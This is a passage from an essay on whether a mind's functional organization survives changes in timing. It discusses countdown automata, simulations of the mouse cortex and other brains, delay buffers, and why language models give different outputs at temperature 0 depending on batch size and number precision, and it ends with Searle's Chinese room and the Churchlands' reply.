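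- G is the go countdown. The arrow sets it to 48, and it falls by 1 at every step until it reaches 0.
- S is the stop countdown. It is off until the signal sets it to 20, and then it falls by 1 at every step until it reaches 0.
- R is the response. It starts as "waiting", changes to "press" if G reaches 0 first, and changes to "hold" if S reaches 0 first. After that it stays the same.

The signal comes at step 25, so S reaches 0 at step 45, when G is still at 3. R changes to "hold", and the automaton doesn't press the key. The starting value of G can depend on other components, such as one that represents alertness, so that go times vary between trials.

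If the stop process takes a fifth longer, the signal has to set S to 24. S then reaches 0 at step 49, one step after G, and the automaton presses the key. Counting "off", S now needs 26 possible states instead of 22, so by Chalmers's definition the automaton has a different organization.

As with the relay chains, the automaton stays the same if each step takes 100 milliseconds instead of 10. But if the signal still comes 250 milliseconds after the arrow, it arrives between steps 2 and 3, and S reaches 0 at about step 23 instead of step 45.

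If the go process finishes at 451 milliseconds and the stop process at 458, both finish during the same 10-millisecond step, so the rules for R need a way to break the tie. Any rule will give the wrong result in some close races unless the steps are shorter.

Countdowns also cause a problem for systems without races. If one process in a Kahn network takes 24 steps instead of 20, every queue still carries the same values in the same order. But all the components of a CSA update simultaneously, so its rules cannot leave the number of steps open. They have to specify 20 or 24, so the two networks count as different automata.

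Chalmers's requirement of a "fine enough grain" suggests a more lenient standard. A description of a system's behavioral capacities can omit a delay that does not affect which outputs the system can produce, unless those capacities include responding by a certain time. Even so, the slower network is not clearly a functional isomorph of the original. Because one part lags behind the others, there is no way to match times in the two networks so that every part is in the same state as its counterpart. Organizational invariance does not settle whether two such networks would have the same experiences, even though they would always give the same answers.

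## A mouse cortex simulated more slowly than real time

When an automaton counts down to an action, the delay is a number of steps, and each step can take any amount of clock time. Delays work the same way in large brain simulations. One of the most detailed simulations covers the whole mouse cortex and runs on Fugaku, a Japanese supercomputer. Rin Kuriyama, Kaaya Akira and colleagues, from several Japanese institutions and the Allen Institute in Seattle, presented it at a conference in November 2025.

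The model has 9 million neurons and 26 billion synapses, or connections between neurons, according to the *Publication* page in the documentation for Neulite, the program that ran it. The Allen Institute says the model has 86 connected brain regions. Each neuron is modeled as a branching tree of hundreds of compartments. Anton Arkhipov of the Allen Institute told GeekWire (2025) that the full simulation took no more than 32 seconds of clock time for each second of simulated time. Neulite's *Configuration* gives a default time step of 0.1 milliseconds. At that setting, a simulated second has 10,000 steps, which take an average of up to 3.2 milliseconds of clock time each.

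Nobody has shown that this model is a mind, and it leaves out a lot that a mouse has. Its connections do not change with experience. It has no neuromodulators, the chemicals that adjust how whole groups of neurons respond, and no detailed input from the senses. According to Neulite's *Specifications and Limitations*, the only input the program can give a neuron is a constant current. Arkhipov told GeekWire that getting such a model to run does not guarantee that it is complete or accurate. But the machine would handle time in much the same way if the model were better.

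### Faster and slower simulations

A simulation's speed depends on both the machine and how detailed its neurons are. *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* (2026) reports that a detailed model of the touch area of a rat's cortex takes about six days on 120 processors to simulate ten minutes, which is about 860 times slower than real time. *Digital Twin Brain* (2023) lists older simulations with simpler neurons. One of them, with 1.86 billion neurons, ran almost 2,500 times slower than real time on the K computer, Fugaku's predecessor.

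*CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger simulation than that of the mouse cortex, with 86 billion neurons, about as many as a human brain has, and 100 trillion synapses. It ran on a supercomputer in Shenzhen. The simulated neurons have no branches. Each one adds up its inputs, gradually loses some of the total, and fires if the total reaches a threshold.

The fastest simulations are of small networks. Researchers often test their machines on a model of one square millimeter of cortex, with about 77,000 simple neurons and 300 million synapses. In *Fast and Flexible Spiking Network Simulations on Massively Distributed On-Chip Memory Accelerators*, Schöfmann, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2026) ran this model 22.7 times faster than real time on four machine-learning chips, simulating 15 minutes in about 40 seconds.

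Other groups build neuromorphic hardware, which imitates some features of neurons directly. SpiNNaker consists of many small digital processors and was designed for time steps of 1 millisecond. It first simulated the square millimeter of cortex 20 times slower than real time, using steps of 0.1 milliseconds. Its users later reached real time by dividing the work on the synapses differently. BrainScaleS-2 uses analog circuits and runs about a thousand times faster than a brain, but each chip holds only 131,072 synapses. Schöfmann and colleagues calculate that the square millimeter of cortex would need over 2,000 of these chips.

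| Simulation | Clock time for one simulated second |
|---|---|
| 1.86 billion simple neurons on the K computer | 2,482 s |
| Detailed model of a rat's touch cortex on 120 processors | About 860 s |
| Detailed model of the whole mouse cortex on Fugaku | Up to 32 s |
| One square millimeter of cortex on SpiNNaker, at first | 20 s |
| The same model on SpiNNaker, later | 1 s |
| The same model on four machine-learning chips | 0.044 s |
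| Small networks on BrainScaleS-2 | About 0.001 s |

In BrainScaleS-2, a neuron's voltage is a physical voltage in a circuit, whereas software on the other machines calculates both voltages and the times of events as numbers. The physical voltage rises and falls about a thousand times faster than a living neuron's, so if two neurons in the model fire 5 milliseconds apart, two circuits on the chip produce spikes about 5 microseconds apart. This is close to a uniform change of speed, with the factor below 1.

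### How a digital simulation keeps time

Programs that spread a network over many processors usually repeat a cycle of four phases. Schöfmann and colleagues take the names of the phases from NEST, a widely used brain simulator:

1. Update: each processor calculates the next state of its own neurons and records which of them fire.
2. Collocate: it packs these spikes into a compact list.
3. Communicate: the processors exchange their lists.
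4. Deliver: each processor looks up which of its neurons a spike will reach, how strongly and after what delay, and adds the strength to the receiving neuron's delay buffer.

A delay buffer is a row of memory slots, one for each coming time step. In the earlier circuit of three neurons, B's signal needs 5 milliseconds to reach C and A's needs 3. Each step stands for 1 millisecond, and C fires if its inputs for one step add up to 2. C's buffer has six slots, numbered 0 to 5. At each step C reads and empties the next slot, returning to slot 0 after slot 5.

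B fires at step 0, so the program adds 1 to slot 5. A fires at step 2, and since 2 + 3 = 5, the program adds 1 to slot 5 again. At step 5, C reads a total of 2 and fires.

If A and B fire in the same step and have equal delays, their spikes arrive at the same simulated time. Different processors may simulate A and B, and one may calculate its spike several milliseconds of clock time before the other, but the program still adds 1 and 1 to the same slot. When the strengths are fractions, rounding can make the total depend very slightly on the order of the additions, so a program that has to repeat its results exactly must control that order.

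It must also prevent race conditions, because if two threads both read a 0 in slot 5 and both write back a 1, one of the spikes is lost. Feng and colleagues avoid this by assigning each receiving neuron to a single thread, the only one allowed to change that neuron's state. *Distributed simulation of polychronous and plastic spiking neural networks* (2013) reports that in another program with such precautions, the same neurons fired at the same simulated times regardless of how many processes or processor cores shared the work.

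Even events at different simulated times can be computed in the wrong order. NEST's *Scheduling and simulation flow* explains that no neuron can affect another sooner than the shortest delay in the network. The program therefore updates each neuron for that whole period at once, and the processors exchange spikes only at the end of it. If the shortest delay is 1.5 milliseconds, the program may calculate 1.5 milliseconds of neuron X's activity, including a spike at 1.4 milliseconds, before it starts on neuron Y, which fires at 0.2 milliseconds. Y's spike is then computed after X's, although it comes earlier in simulated time. The reversal does no harm because neither spike could have influenced the other, which makes them concurrent in Lamport's terms.

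Feng and colleagues use long delays differently. The average delay in their model is about 76 steps. When the network has spare capacity, their program sends spikes early, but the receiving neurons cannot respond to them until the correct step.

At the end of each step, all the processors wait for the slowest one. If three of them finish in 2 milliseconds and a fourth takes 3.2, the step takes 3.2 milliseconds. If the fourth slows down to 32 milliseconds, the whole simulated cortex runs ten times slower but produces exactly the same spikes, because waiting slows every part of it equally. A slow chip in Ann's brain changed what she did because the rest of her brain didn't wait for it.

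Changing a stored delay changes how the simulated circuit behaves, even though the computer does about the same amount of work in the same clock time. If an engineer doubles A's stored delay, C stays silent, just as it did when A's signal really took twice as long.

The ratio of clock time to simulated time probably varies. Delivering spikes takes computation, so a simulated millisecond in which many neurons fire should take longer than one in which few do. The work is also uneven between processors. In Schöfmann and colleagues' simulation, each thread handles an average of 2.7 active synapses per step, but they predict that the busiest handles about 5 to 14 times as many, depending on how they divide the network. Adding processors can also slow a simulation down. When they used eight chips instead of four, the speed fell from 22.7 times real time to 15.6 at best.

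### When steps and rounding change the result

A simulation's results do not depend on how long the computer takes to run each step, but they can depend on how much simulated time each step covers. NEST normally records a spike at the end of the step in which the neuron crossed its threshold. With steps of 0.1 milliseconds, neurons that reach their thresholds at 5.01 and 5.09 milliseconds both fire at 5.1, so the 0.08-millisecond gap between them disappears. If the second neuron reaches its threshold at 5.11 instead, it fires at 5.2, and the gap remains 0.10 milliseconds. This rounding matters if another neuron's response depends on which spike came first, or on whether both fell within a narrow window.

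Delays cause a similar problem. They can be a fraction of a millisecond between neighboring neurons and several milliseconds between brain regions, according to *Routing brain traffic through the von Neumann bottleneck* (2021). NEST normally rounds them to a whole number of steps. The program used for the mouse cortex accepts only whole numbers as delays. Its documentation gives other times in milliseconds, so it apparently rounds delays to the nearest millisecond.

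Rounding delays to the nearest millisecond could change how a circuit behaves. Suppose neurons A and B fire together, and C fires only if their signals reach it within 1 millisecond of each other. The signals take 2.6 and 4.4 milliseconds, so they arrive 1.8 milliseconds apart and C does not fire. After rounding, the delays are 3 and 4 milliseconds, so the signals arrive 1 millisecond apart and C fires.

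An error like this would usually matter little in a rate code, but it might matter in a coincidence code. For example, if a sound reaches a barn owl's two ears at most 0.2 milliseconds apart, a simulated owl with steps of 0.1 milliseconds could distinguish only about five directions. Some of NEST's neuron models calculate exactly when a neuron crosses its threshold within a step, and its *cont_delay_synapse* connections can have delays that aren't a whole number of steps. These features help when spike timing is important, but they don't remove every approximation error.

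A coarse time step can therefore change which states follow which, as well as make a recording of the simulation less detailed. This change can give the simulated circuit a different functional organization from the circuit it is meant to copy. Running the same steps on a slower computer cannot have this effect, because the same states still occur in the same order.

### Whether stored delays are enough

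The mouse model combines data from many animals, so there is no particular mouse whose cortex it copies or whose experiences it might share. Even if a better program reproduced one mouse's brain in enough detail, and simulated its body and surroundings too, its delays would still be numbers in memory. Does relative timing have to exist as physical intervals between events in the machine, or is it enough for the stored delays to have the right effects?

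Chalmers argues that carrying out the right computation is enough for a machine to have a mind, as long as each of its states reliably causes the right next one. He grants that most properties do not follow from computation, since his workstation could carry out the same computation as a stomach without digesting anything. But he argues that a system has a mind because of its causal organization, which a workstation carrying out a brain's computation would share with the brain.

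In *The Causal Topography of Cognition*, the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad (2012) argues that a computer can model almost any physical process, but that modeling a process is not the same as carrying it out, and that minds are no exception. A simulated furnace cannot heat a real house, and a simulated heart pumps no real blood. A simulated solar system can capture every gravitational interaction although nothing in the computer orbits anything. The computer does have a causal structure, that of hardware running a program, but Harnad says this is the wrong one for planetary motion.

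Harnad thinks we make the mistake only about minds because feeling is invisible to everyone except the one who feels. We can see that simulated planets don't move, but not whether a simulated brain feels. Feeling might be a dynamical property, like heat or motion, which a system has because it obeys the right differential equations and not because it runs the right program. Harnad calls this possibility "dynamism". It doesn't require neurons or the brain's chemistry, since some other physical system might have suitable dynamics.

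This also gives Harnad a reply to Chalmers's Dancing Qualia argument. If someone switched between a brain that feels and a simulation that doesn't, the two would behave identically by Chalmers's premise, so the simulation would also report that it feels and nobody outside could detect the change. Chalmers says that any noticing which had no effect on processing would be a "thin" event. Harnad answers that the difference could be as great as the one between being conscious and not, even though the premise prevents anyone from reporting it. He seems right that the thought experiment doesn't rule this out, but that only leaves dynamism possible. A supporter would still need a positive reason to think that feeling is more like heat than like computation.

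### Both arguments applied to one delay buffer

Harnad does not discuss delays, but his distinction applies easily to the 3 milliseconds between A and C. In a brain, the signal spends that time traveling along a nerve fiber. Nothing travels in the simulation, which stores a 1 in slot 5 until C reads it.

The buffer passes the main test in Chalmers's account. If A had fired one step later, the 1 would have gone into the next slot and C would have read it one step later. If A had not fired, there would have been no 1 to read. Both statements are true because of how the machine works, even on runs where A fires on time.

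The requirement that each component of a CSA correspond to a distinct physical region is harder to apply. On Fugaku the neurons are fairly well separated. Feng and colleagues report that the mouse simulation used 145,728 nodes with 48 cores each, so there was on average little more than one neuron per core. The difficulty is with the signals on their way to C. In a chain of relays, the last relay before C always holds the signal one step away. In the buffer, no region has that role permanently, because the signal one step away is in slot 3 at step 2, in slot 4 at step 3, and so on.

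On a strict reading, then, the buffer implements a CSA whose components are the slots and a counter, which differs from the CSA that the chain of relays implements. A programmer could make them match by having the computer copy every entry one slot along at each step, but this would waste time and wouldn't change when C fires. It would be strange if a mouse's experience depended on this choice. Chalmers says there may be alternatives to requiring a distinct region for each component, and a defender of organizational invariance could let the assignment of slots to components rotate. This need not revive Putnam's argument that even a rock implements every finite automaton, because the rotation follows one simple rule that could be written down before the run, and the machine would still have to be able to respond correctly from states that never occur during it.

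To save memory, Feng and colleagues' program can discard the list of connections and recalculate the same targets, strengths and delays from a fixed starting number whenever a neuron's spike is due. This is compatible with Chalmers's account as long as the connections never change, because a fixed delay can be part of the rules rather than a component with its own states. If learning changed the connections, the machine would have to store the changes.

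A computer can really delay a signal by storing it, provided the computer runs at the right speed. A digital echo unit for an electric guitar, for example, stores the sound in a buffer much like C's and plays it back a moment later. One could say, on Harnad's side, that C's buffer delays a simulated signal only in the sense that a simulated furnace heats a simulated house. But delays differ from heat in this respect, because a computer can't warm a room by calculating a higher temperature.

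Fugaku runs the simulation too slowly for a real neuron. If a living neuron in a dish took C's place and received the simulated signals through an electrode, signals half a millisecond apart in simulated time would reach it about 16 milliseconds apart, and it would not fire. The simulated C does fire, because its own window is slowed by the same factor. This difference shows that the machine could not replace part of a living brain, but not that anything is wrong with the timing among the simulated neurons.

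Someone who thinks that experience requires physical intervals still has to say how fine those intervals must be. Events 100 simulated milliseconds apart occur about 3.2 seconds apart on Fugaku, and events 200 simulated milliseconds apart occur about 6.4 seconds apart, so at that scale the machine has physical intervals in roughly the right ratio. Events can occur in the wrong order only if they are closer together than the period in which processors work independently. If the processors exchange spikes at least once every simulated millisecond, that period is no longer than the smallest offset the rats could detect in their touch cortex. For intervals known to affect what an animal does, the disagreement would then mostly be about ratios, which vary because busy steps take longer than quiet ones.

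BrainScaleS-2 would do better on this requirement, since its circuits produce spikes at physical intervals close to the right ratios. Meeting the requirement would not necessarily satisfy Harnad, who says the dynamics of a computer's hardware are irrelevant to cognition and expects the relevant dynamics to be in the senses, the movements and the processes that connect them. Nor would it meet the criteria of integrated information theory, which most computer simulations fail because of the causal structure of their hardware. The requirement of physical intervals needs a separate argument, since it does not follow from the fact that a simulated furnace gives off no heat.

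## A language model whose output depends on the size of the batch

The program that simulates the mouse cortex can produce the same spikes on a slow computer as on a fast one, as long as it controls the order in which it adds a neuron's inputs. Services that run language models usually let the order of additions vary with the number of people using them. A model can therefore answer the same prompt differently at busy and quiet times, even with a setting that should remove all randomness.

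A language model writes text one token at a time. A token is a word or part of a word. At each step the model calculates a probability for every token it could write next. Usually the program picks a token at random according to these probabilities, and a setting called temperature controls how strongly it favors the more likely ones. At temperature 0 it always picks the most likely token, which engineers call greedy decoding, so the same prompt should always get the same answer.

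### Sums that depend on the order of addition

Computers keep a limited number of digits for each number, so they have to round after most additions. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a blog post that Horace He wrote with others at the AI company in September 2025, gives this example:

(0.1 + 1e20) − 1e20 = 0

0.1 + (1e20 − 1e20) = 0.1

1e20 is a 1 followed by twenty zeros. In the first line, 0.1 is too small to affect any of the digits the computer keeps, so adding it to 1e20 changes nothing. In the second line, the large numbers cancel first, so the result is 0.1. The post also describes a program that added the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders and got 102 different totals, all extremely close to the true total of zero.

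A language model has to compute an enormous number of long sums to produce the next token. Programmers call such a sum a reduction, because it reduces many numbers to one. A chip with many cores can split a reduction into parts, give each part to a different core, and add up the partial results.

Splitting a sum between cores can change the total. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 100, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.4. If one core adds them from left to right, it first gets 100.4, which rounds to 100. The same happens with the other two additions, so the total is 100. If two cores take two numbers each, the first gets 100 and the second gets 0.8. Their sum, 100.8, rounds to 101.

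### How other people's requests change a sum

A server collects requests from many users into a batch and calculates the next token for all of them together, because this uses the chip (usually a graphics processor, or GPU) much more efficiently. Small programs called kernels carry out single operations on the chip. In a large batch, each core can calculate whole sums for different requests. With a small batch, this would leave some cores idle, so the kernel may split each sum between several cores. In the three-digit example, a user might get 100 when sharing the chip with many others and 101 when using it alone.

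Batch size also affects the arithmetic in other ways. Some kernels use different hardware instructions for small batches, which can add numbers in a different order. When the model computes attention over 1,000 earlier tokens, a kernel might divide them into four groups of 250 in one batch and leave them undivided in another. Kernels usually switch methods only at certain batch sizes, so not every change in size has an effect.

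Many people instead blamed a race between cores, in which each core adds its result to a shared total as soon as it finishes, so the order of the additions depends on which cores finish first. *Indeterminism in Large Language Models* (Georgii, Nakajima and colleagues, 2025) attributes the variation to rounding combined with an arbitrary order of execution. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) also describes the order as depending on how the chip schedules its threads, and the blog post quotes it as an example of the common view.

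Thinking Machines Lab disputes this explanation. Some kernels do let cores race in this way, but calculating the next token normally doesn't use them. Each core either does a whole sum itself or contributes a partial result that the kernel combines with the others in a fixed order. When He's program repeated the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times, the results were identical to the last bit. But multiplying one row of numbers alone gave a different result from multiplying it along with 2,047 other rows.

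So if a server receives exactly the same batches, it gives the same outputs. Answers vary mainly because the load on the server varies. There is still a race, because another user's request joins the batch if it arrives before the server starts its next step. The server checks which requests are waiting and proceeds without waiting for more, which a process in a Kahn network is not allowed to do.

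### Eighty answers to one prompt

Thinking Machines Lab gave a large open model, Qwen3-235B, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0. The model produced 80 different answers, each 1,000 tokens long, and the most common one appeared 78 times.

All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, which included Feynman's date of birth, May 11, 1918. They first differed at the next token, where the model began to name his birthplace. 992 answers continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". Most of the variation must have come later, since the 992 "Queens" answers still ended up as dozens of different texts.

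The researchers then replaced the kernels with batch-invariant ones, which add up the numbers for each request in the same order whatever else is in the batch. For example, a batch-invariant kernel might always divide 1,000 earlier tokens into three groups of 256 and one of 232. With these kernels, all 1,000 answers were identical. This is strong evidence that the batches caused the variation, since the kernels removed it without changing the model or the prompt.

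A rounding difference changes a token only when two tokens are nearly tied. In an example from Yuan and colleagues, one run gave "know" a probability of 49.75 percent and "have" 43.91 percent. Another run gave "have" 46.65 percent and "know" 46.64 percent, so it produced "have" by a margin of 0.01 percentage points.

*Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (Du, Khan and colleagues, 2026) compared runs of the same model in two number formats, instead of two batch sizes, and found the same pattern. The rounding errors that built up inside the model were about as large at steps where the token changed as at steps where it didn't, but the gap between the scores of the top two tokens differed. In one test, the median gap was about 0.00001 for prompts whose outputs diverged and 5.9 for prompts whose outputs agreed. Of the 59 prompts whose outputs diverged, 30 had an exact tie in one of the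 formats.

After the first difference, the texts tend to differ more and more, because each token a language model produces depends on the tokens it has already produced. A run that has written "have" is continuing a different sentence from a run that has written "know", so their probabilities for the next token differ by much more than rounding error.

### The effect of precision on text and accuracy

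The number format determines how large the rounding errors are. Most language models run in BF16, a 16-bit format that stores 7 binary digits after the leading one. FP16 stores 10, and the 32-bit format FP32 stores 23. In BF16, adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 in that order gives about 1.008, but adding 0.0016, 1 and 0.0027 in that order gives exactly 1. In FP32, both orders give the same result.

In *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, Khatri (2026) changed only the batch size for three small models. In BF16, this changed the first token of 2.1 percent of outputs, and by the twentieth token, the tokens differed in 25 percent of runs. In FP32, no token changed in 5,610 outputs per model.

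Longer outputs diverge more often. In *Vega-Fafnir* (2026), putting a prompt in a batch of four, with filler to make the prompts equally long, changed 69 percent of 150 outputs within 128 tokens. The paper also tested a common way to speed up a model by reorganizing its arithmetic. A faster program guesses several tokens, and the model checks them together. Checking four at a time changed 60 percent of the outputs, even though no other users were involved.

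The load on a model can change the text it writes without changing its final answer. *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested two models on 1,319 school math problems under three loads: 8 problems at a time, 64 at a time, and all at once. The load changed the text for 790 problems with one model and 484 with the other, but it changed the final answer for only 33 and 16. The first model's accuracy was 93.7, 93.9 and 94.0 percent under the three loads, and the second's was 94.7, 94.9 and 94.6 percent.

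The effects are larger for models that write long chains of reasoning before they answer. Yuan and colleagues ran one such model on 30 math competition problems with 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size. In BF16, its accuracy had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points across these combinations, and the standard deviation of its answer length on a given problem averaged more than 9,000 tokens. In FP32, both were zero. On a larger set of problems, over 90 percent of the outputs diverged at some point in BF16, compared with 2.2 percent in FP32.

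FP32 takes about twice as much memory and time as BF16. Yuan and colleagues therefore propose storing the model in 16 bits and converting each part to 32 bits just before using it. This method used 34 percent less memory than full FP32, and fewer than 3.4 percent of the outputs diverged. Computing in 32 bits makes near-ties less likely to come out differently, but the order of the additions still varies.

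### The cost of repeatable answers

Batch-invariant kernels are slower because they can't always use the fastest method for the current batch. In the Thinking Machines Lab experiments, generating 1,000 short texts took 26 seconds with the normal kernels. It took 55 seconds with the first batch-invariant version and 42 after an improvement to one kernel.

SGLang and vLLM, two widely used programs for serving language models, now have deterministic modes based on this method. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) announced SGLang's mode within weeks of the blog post. But in January 2026, *LLM-42* reported that a single request for a repeatable answer could force a whole batch onto the slower kernels and cut the server's output by 56 percent. It described deterministic serving as mostly limited to debugging and verification.

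Several groups have since tried to reduce the slowdown. *LLM-42* generates text with the fast kernels, then checks it using a fixed order of additions and redoes whatever doesn't match. *CoRun* (2026) fills small batches so that their size never changes. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) examines whether further training can make near-ties less common. Xin and colleagues keep many of the fast kernels but prevent the server from choosing between them according to the batch. Their system takes 1.04 to 1.17 times as long per token as normal serving, compared with 1.67 to 10.3 times for existing deterministic modes.

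Repeatable answers therefore no longer take much extra computing, but users of commercial services still can't count on them. Anthropic warns in its documentation that results are not fully deterministic even at temperature 0, and *GYROval* (2026) reports that hosted services don't guarantee repeatable results. Xin and colleagues' outputs match only on the same kind of installation with the same settings. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) describes a system meant to give identical results on different models of GPU.

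### A slow server and its users

If an engineer lowers a GPU's clock speed to a tenth and changes nothing else, the GPU will do the same additions in the same order when given the same batches. The language model will therefore produce the same text, but take ten times as long. Replacing the GPU with a slower one could change the text, because the new GPU's kernels may add numbers in a different order.

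But the batches stay the same only if the users slow down too. Suppose four requests arrive per second, each answer takes 100 steps, and each step takes 20 milliseconds whatever the size of the batch. An answer then takes 2 seconds, so the server works on an average of 4 × 2 = 8 requests at a time. If the server runs at a tenth of the speed, an answer takes 20 seconds. If requests keep arriving at the old rate and the server has room for them, the average batch grows to 80. The kernels may then switch to a different method, and the text may change. If requests also arrive at a tenth of the old rate, the average batch is still 8.

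| Change | Batches | Text at temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|
| GPU and requests both ten times slower | Same | Same |
| Only the GPU ten times slower | Larger | May change |
| One stranger's request slightly later | May differ for a few steps | May change |
| Either of the last two, with batch-invariant kernels | Differ as before | Same |

The third row is the most surprising because the stranger's message can affect the output without being part of the conversation. Its content makes no difference, but its timing can change how many rows of numbers the chip processes together.

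### Whether two runs share a functional organization

Nobody has shown that a language model has experiences, but we can still ask whether two runs of the same prompt count as the same under organizational invariance. The answer depends partly on what we take the system to be. If it is the whole server, every user's request is an input, so a busy server and a quiet one have the same functional organization but receive different inputs, like an owl that hears a mouse one night and nothing the next.

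If the system is the part of the computation that produces one conversation, the other requests are part of its circumstances rather than inputs to it, and they affect which dependency relations hold inside it. In *How many digital minds can dance on the streaming multiprocessors*, Shiller (2025) discusses which of these systems could be a mind, given that a cluster of GPUs interweaves the computations for many conversations. He considers one view on which the cluster could contain many interwoven minds and another on which it could contain at most one. He finds both coherent and sees no clear way to decide between them.

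We can treat one conversation as the system and describe it at the level of exact numbers. When two cores share the sum of 100, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.4, one of them holds the partial result 0.8, a value that never occurs in the machine when one core does the whole sum. The two methods have different parts with different dependencies, so they would implement different CSAs even if both totals rounded to the same number.

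A coarser description could leave out how the machine calculates each sum and ignore the last digits of the result. Khatri's experiments suggest that such a description would fit both runs well as long as they produce the same text. He trained small programs called probes to read simple facts from a model's internal numbers, such as whether a message was spam. Changing the batch size in BF16 moved those numbers by about 1 percent. While the model was generating text, changing the batch size or format altered 0.12 to 0.15 percent of the probes' outputs when the two runs had produced matching tokens, and 12.9 percent when they had not. Khatri calls a numerical change "benign" if it affects no decision and "behaviourally consequential" if it changes a token. Each probe read only one simple fact, so the probes would miss many other differences.

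The coarse description fails when two tokens are nearly tied. If it rounds probabilities to the nearest percent, "know" and "have" both get 47%, and the description doesn't determine which comes next. It could include more digits, but then it would also need to include the order of the additions. Its rules could instead be probabilistic, and Chalmers says his account of implementation extends to probabilistic automata with simple changes. A rule for the Feynman prompt might then give "Queens" a probability of 0.992. But this figure reflects how busy the server was during the experiment, so it is not a fact about the model alone.

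Chalmers's standard makes the right grain depend on which capacities and dispositions count. The load hardly affects the ability to solve school math problems, which favors the coarse description, but it does affect a disposition to write one exact sentence, which favors the fine one. Requiring a disposition that precise seems unreasonable, since no person has one either.

Learning is a harder case because small differences can matter, as they did for connections between neurons. In one common kind of training, one program generates answers and another adjusts the model according to how good they were. The two programs often use different kernels, so they assign slightly different probabilities to the same text. Xin and colleagues tested a training recipe that was known to be fragile. With the usual kernels, the model's score on its training problems fell from 0.73 to 0.44 in about 200 steps.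 When both programs used kernels that matched exactly, the score rose to 0.84.

### Chalmers's reply about noise

Chalmers considers a similar problem for brains. A brain's voltages vary continuously, unlike the states of a CSA, and in a chaotic system a microscopic difference can grow until it changes behavior. A digital simulation might therefore do something the brain would not have done. He replies that brains are noisy, so their correct functioning can't plausibly depend on the tenth decimal place of any quantity. The simulation may not copy what the brain does on a particular occasion, but it will do something the brain could have done "had background noise been a little different". He thinks a defender of artificial intelligence doesn't need to claim more than that.

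The language model is a good test of this reply because we can rerun it under slightly different conditions. In BF16, rounding affects about the third significant digit instead of the tenth, so the disturbance is far larger than the one Chalmers had in mind.

The reply easily covers "Queens, New York" and "New York City", since both are true and the model could naturally write either. It also seems to cover cases where the final answer changes. A student who gets a hard problem right might have gotten it wrong with slightly different noise in her brain, and we wouldn't conclude that she had lost the ability to solve it.

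The large variation in accuracy that Yuan and colleagues found also looks like noise. If a model had an even chance of solving each of 30 problems, its accuracy would have a standard deviation of √(0.25/30), or about 9 percentage points, which is close to what they measured. The comparison is rough, because some problems are easier for a real model than others. But it suggests that changing the hardware and batch size mostly affected which problems the model solved on a given run, rather than its overall ability.

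Rounding follows from the batch and the order of the additions, so someone who knew both could predict the token exactly. One could object that rounding is therefore not noise, but Chalmers's reply doesn't seem to require true randomness, only that the system's abilities don't depend on the small differences, whatever causes them. Messina and Scotta (2026), in *Introducing Background Temperature to Characterise Hidden Randomness in Large Language Models*, also treat rounding as noise. They measure the variation at temperature 0 by finding the temperature at which an ideal system would vary as much. The comparison is apt because, at a very low temperature, random sampling almost always picks the most likely token unless another is nearly as likely.

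A stronger objection is that rounding in a language model is an error. With exact arithmetic, one of the two tokens would almost always have the higher probability, and a run that picks the other has computed the model incorrectly. This is true of the model as a mathematical function, but machines only approximate that function, even with batch-invariant kernels. With one of their models, Xin and colleagues' system produced different texts at two settings, although the text at each setting did not depend on the batch. Fixing the order of additions makes the answer repeatable, but not necessarily the one that exact arithmetic would give.

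The reply on noise supports the claim that two runs with different answers can come from systems with the same mental abilities, but not that the runs involve the same experiences. After one run has written "Queens" and the other "New York", their states no longer correspond, even on a coarse description, so organizational invariance no longer applies. If the model had experiences, they might differ between the two runs from then on.

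The reply also doesn't cover every small change in timing. Different noise changes what a system does on a particular occasion but leaves the overall pattern of its behavior about the same. By contrast, a slower stop process in the stop-signal task raises the failure rate every time someone repeats the experiment.

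## A slowed mind in a world that keeps its speed

In 1980 John Searle imagined himself in a room with baskets of Chinese symbols and a rule book in English. People outside send in questions in Chinese, which he doesn't understand. By following the rules, he sends back answers as good as a native speaker's, but he still understands no Chinese. In his own account of the room in Scientific American (1990), Searle offers it as a refutation of the view that thinking is merely the manipulation of formal symbols.

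A small language model needs about a trillion simple operations to write a hundred words. If Searle ran one by hand in his Chinese room, at one operation per second, his first short answer would take about 32,000 years. The room may seem mindless partly because it is so slow. Churchland and Churchland (1990) report in *Could a Machine Think?* that Searle insists speed is irrelevant, because a slow thinker should still be a real thinker.

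### The luminous room

The Churchlands, both philosophers, answer Searle with a parallel argument about light. In 1864 the physicist James Clerk Maxwell suggested that light consists of electromagnetic waves. They imagine a critic who replies as follows:

1. Electricity and magnetism are forces.
2. The essential property of light is luminance.
3. Forces by themselves are not enough for luminance.
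4. So electricity and magnetism are not enough for light.

To support the third step, the critic describes a man waving a magnet in a dark room. By Maxwell's theory the magnet sends out electromagnetic waves, but the room stays pitch-black. The critic is wrong, since light does consist of electromagnetic waves. The room stays dark because the man is waving the magnet too slowly, by a factor of about 10¹⁵. At one wave per second, each wave is 300,000 kilometers long, while those of visible light are less than a thousandth of a millimeter long. Maxwell could truthfully say that the room is full of a kind of light too feeble for human eyes, but in the 1860s people would have laughed at him.

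The Churchlands agree with Searle that his room understands nothing, because they think that following rules for symbols is the wrong way to build a mind. Their example does not imply that the room would understand Chinese if he worked faster. They use it to challenge his premise that symbols and rules could never produce meaning. They say he relies on how the room seems to us, which is poor evidence when we know so little about how meaning arises.

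The Churchlands are more willing to credit a slow system with thought if it works like a brain. Searle also imagined a gymnasium full of people acting as a network of neurons. The Churchlands calculate that a fair simulation would need at least 10¹⁴ people, the population of more than 10,000 Earths. They say that such a system, if assembled, might be a slow and odd but working brain, and that we should assume by default that it would think "given proper inputs", though they don't say how quickly those inputs should come.

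### Dennett on speed and intelligence

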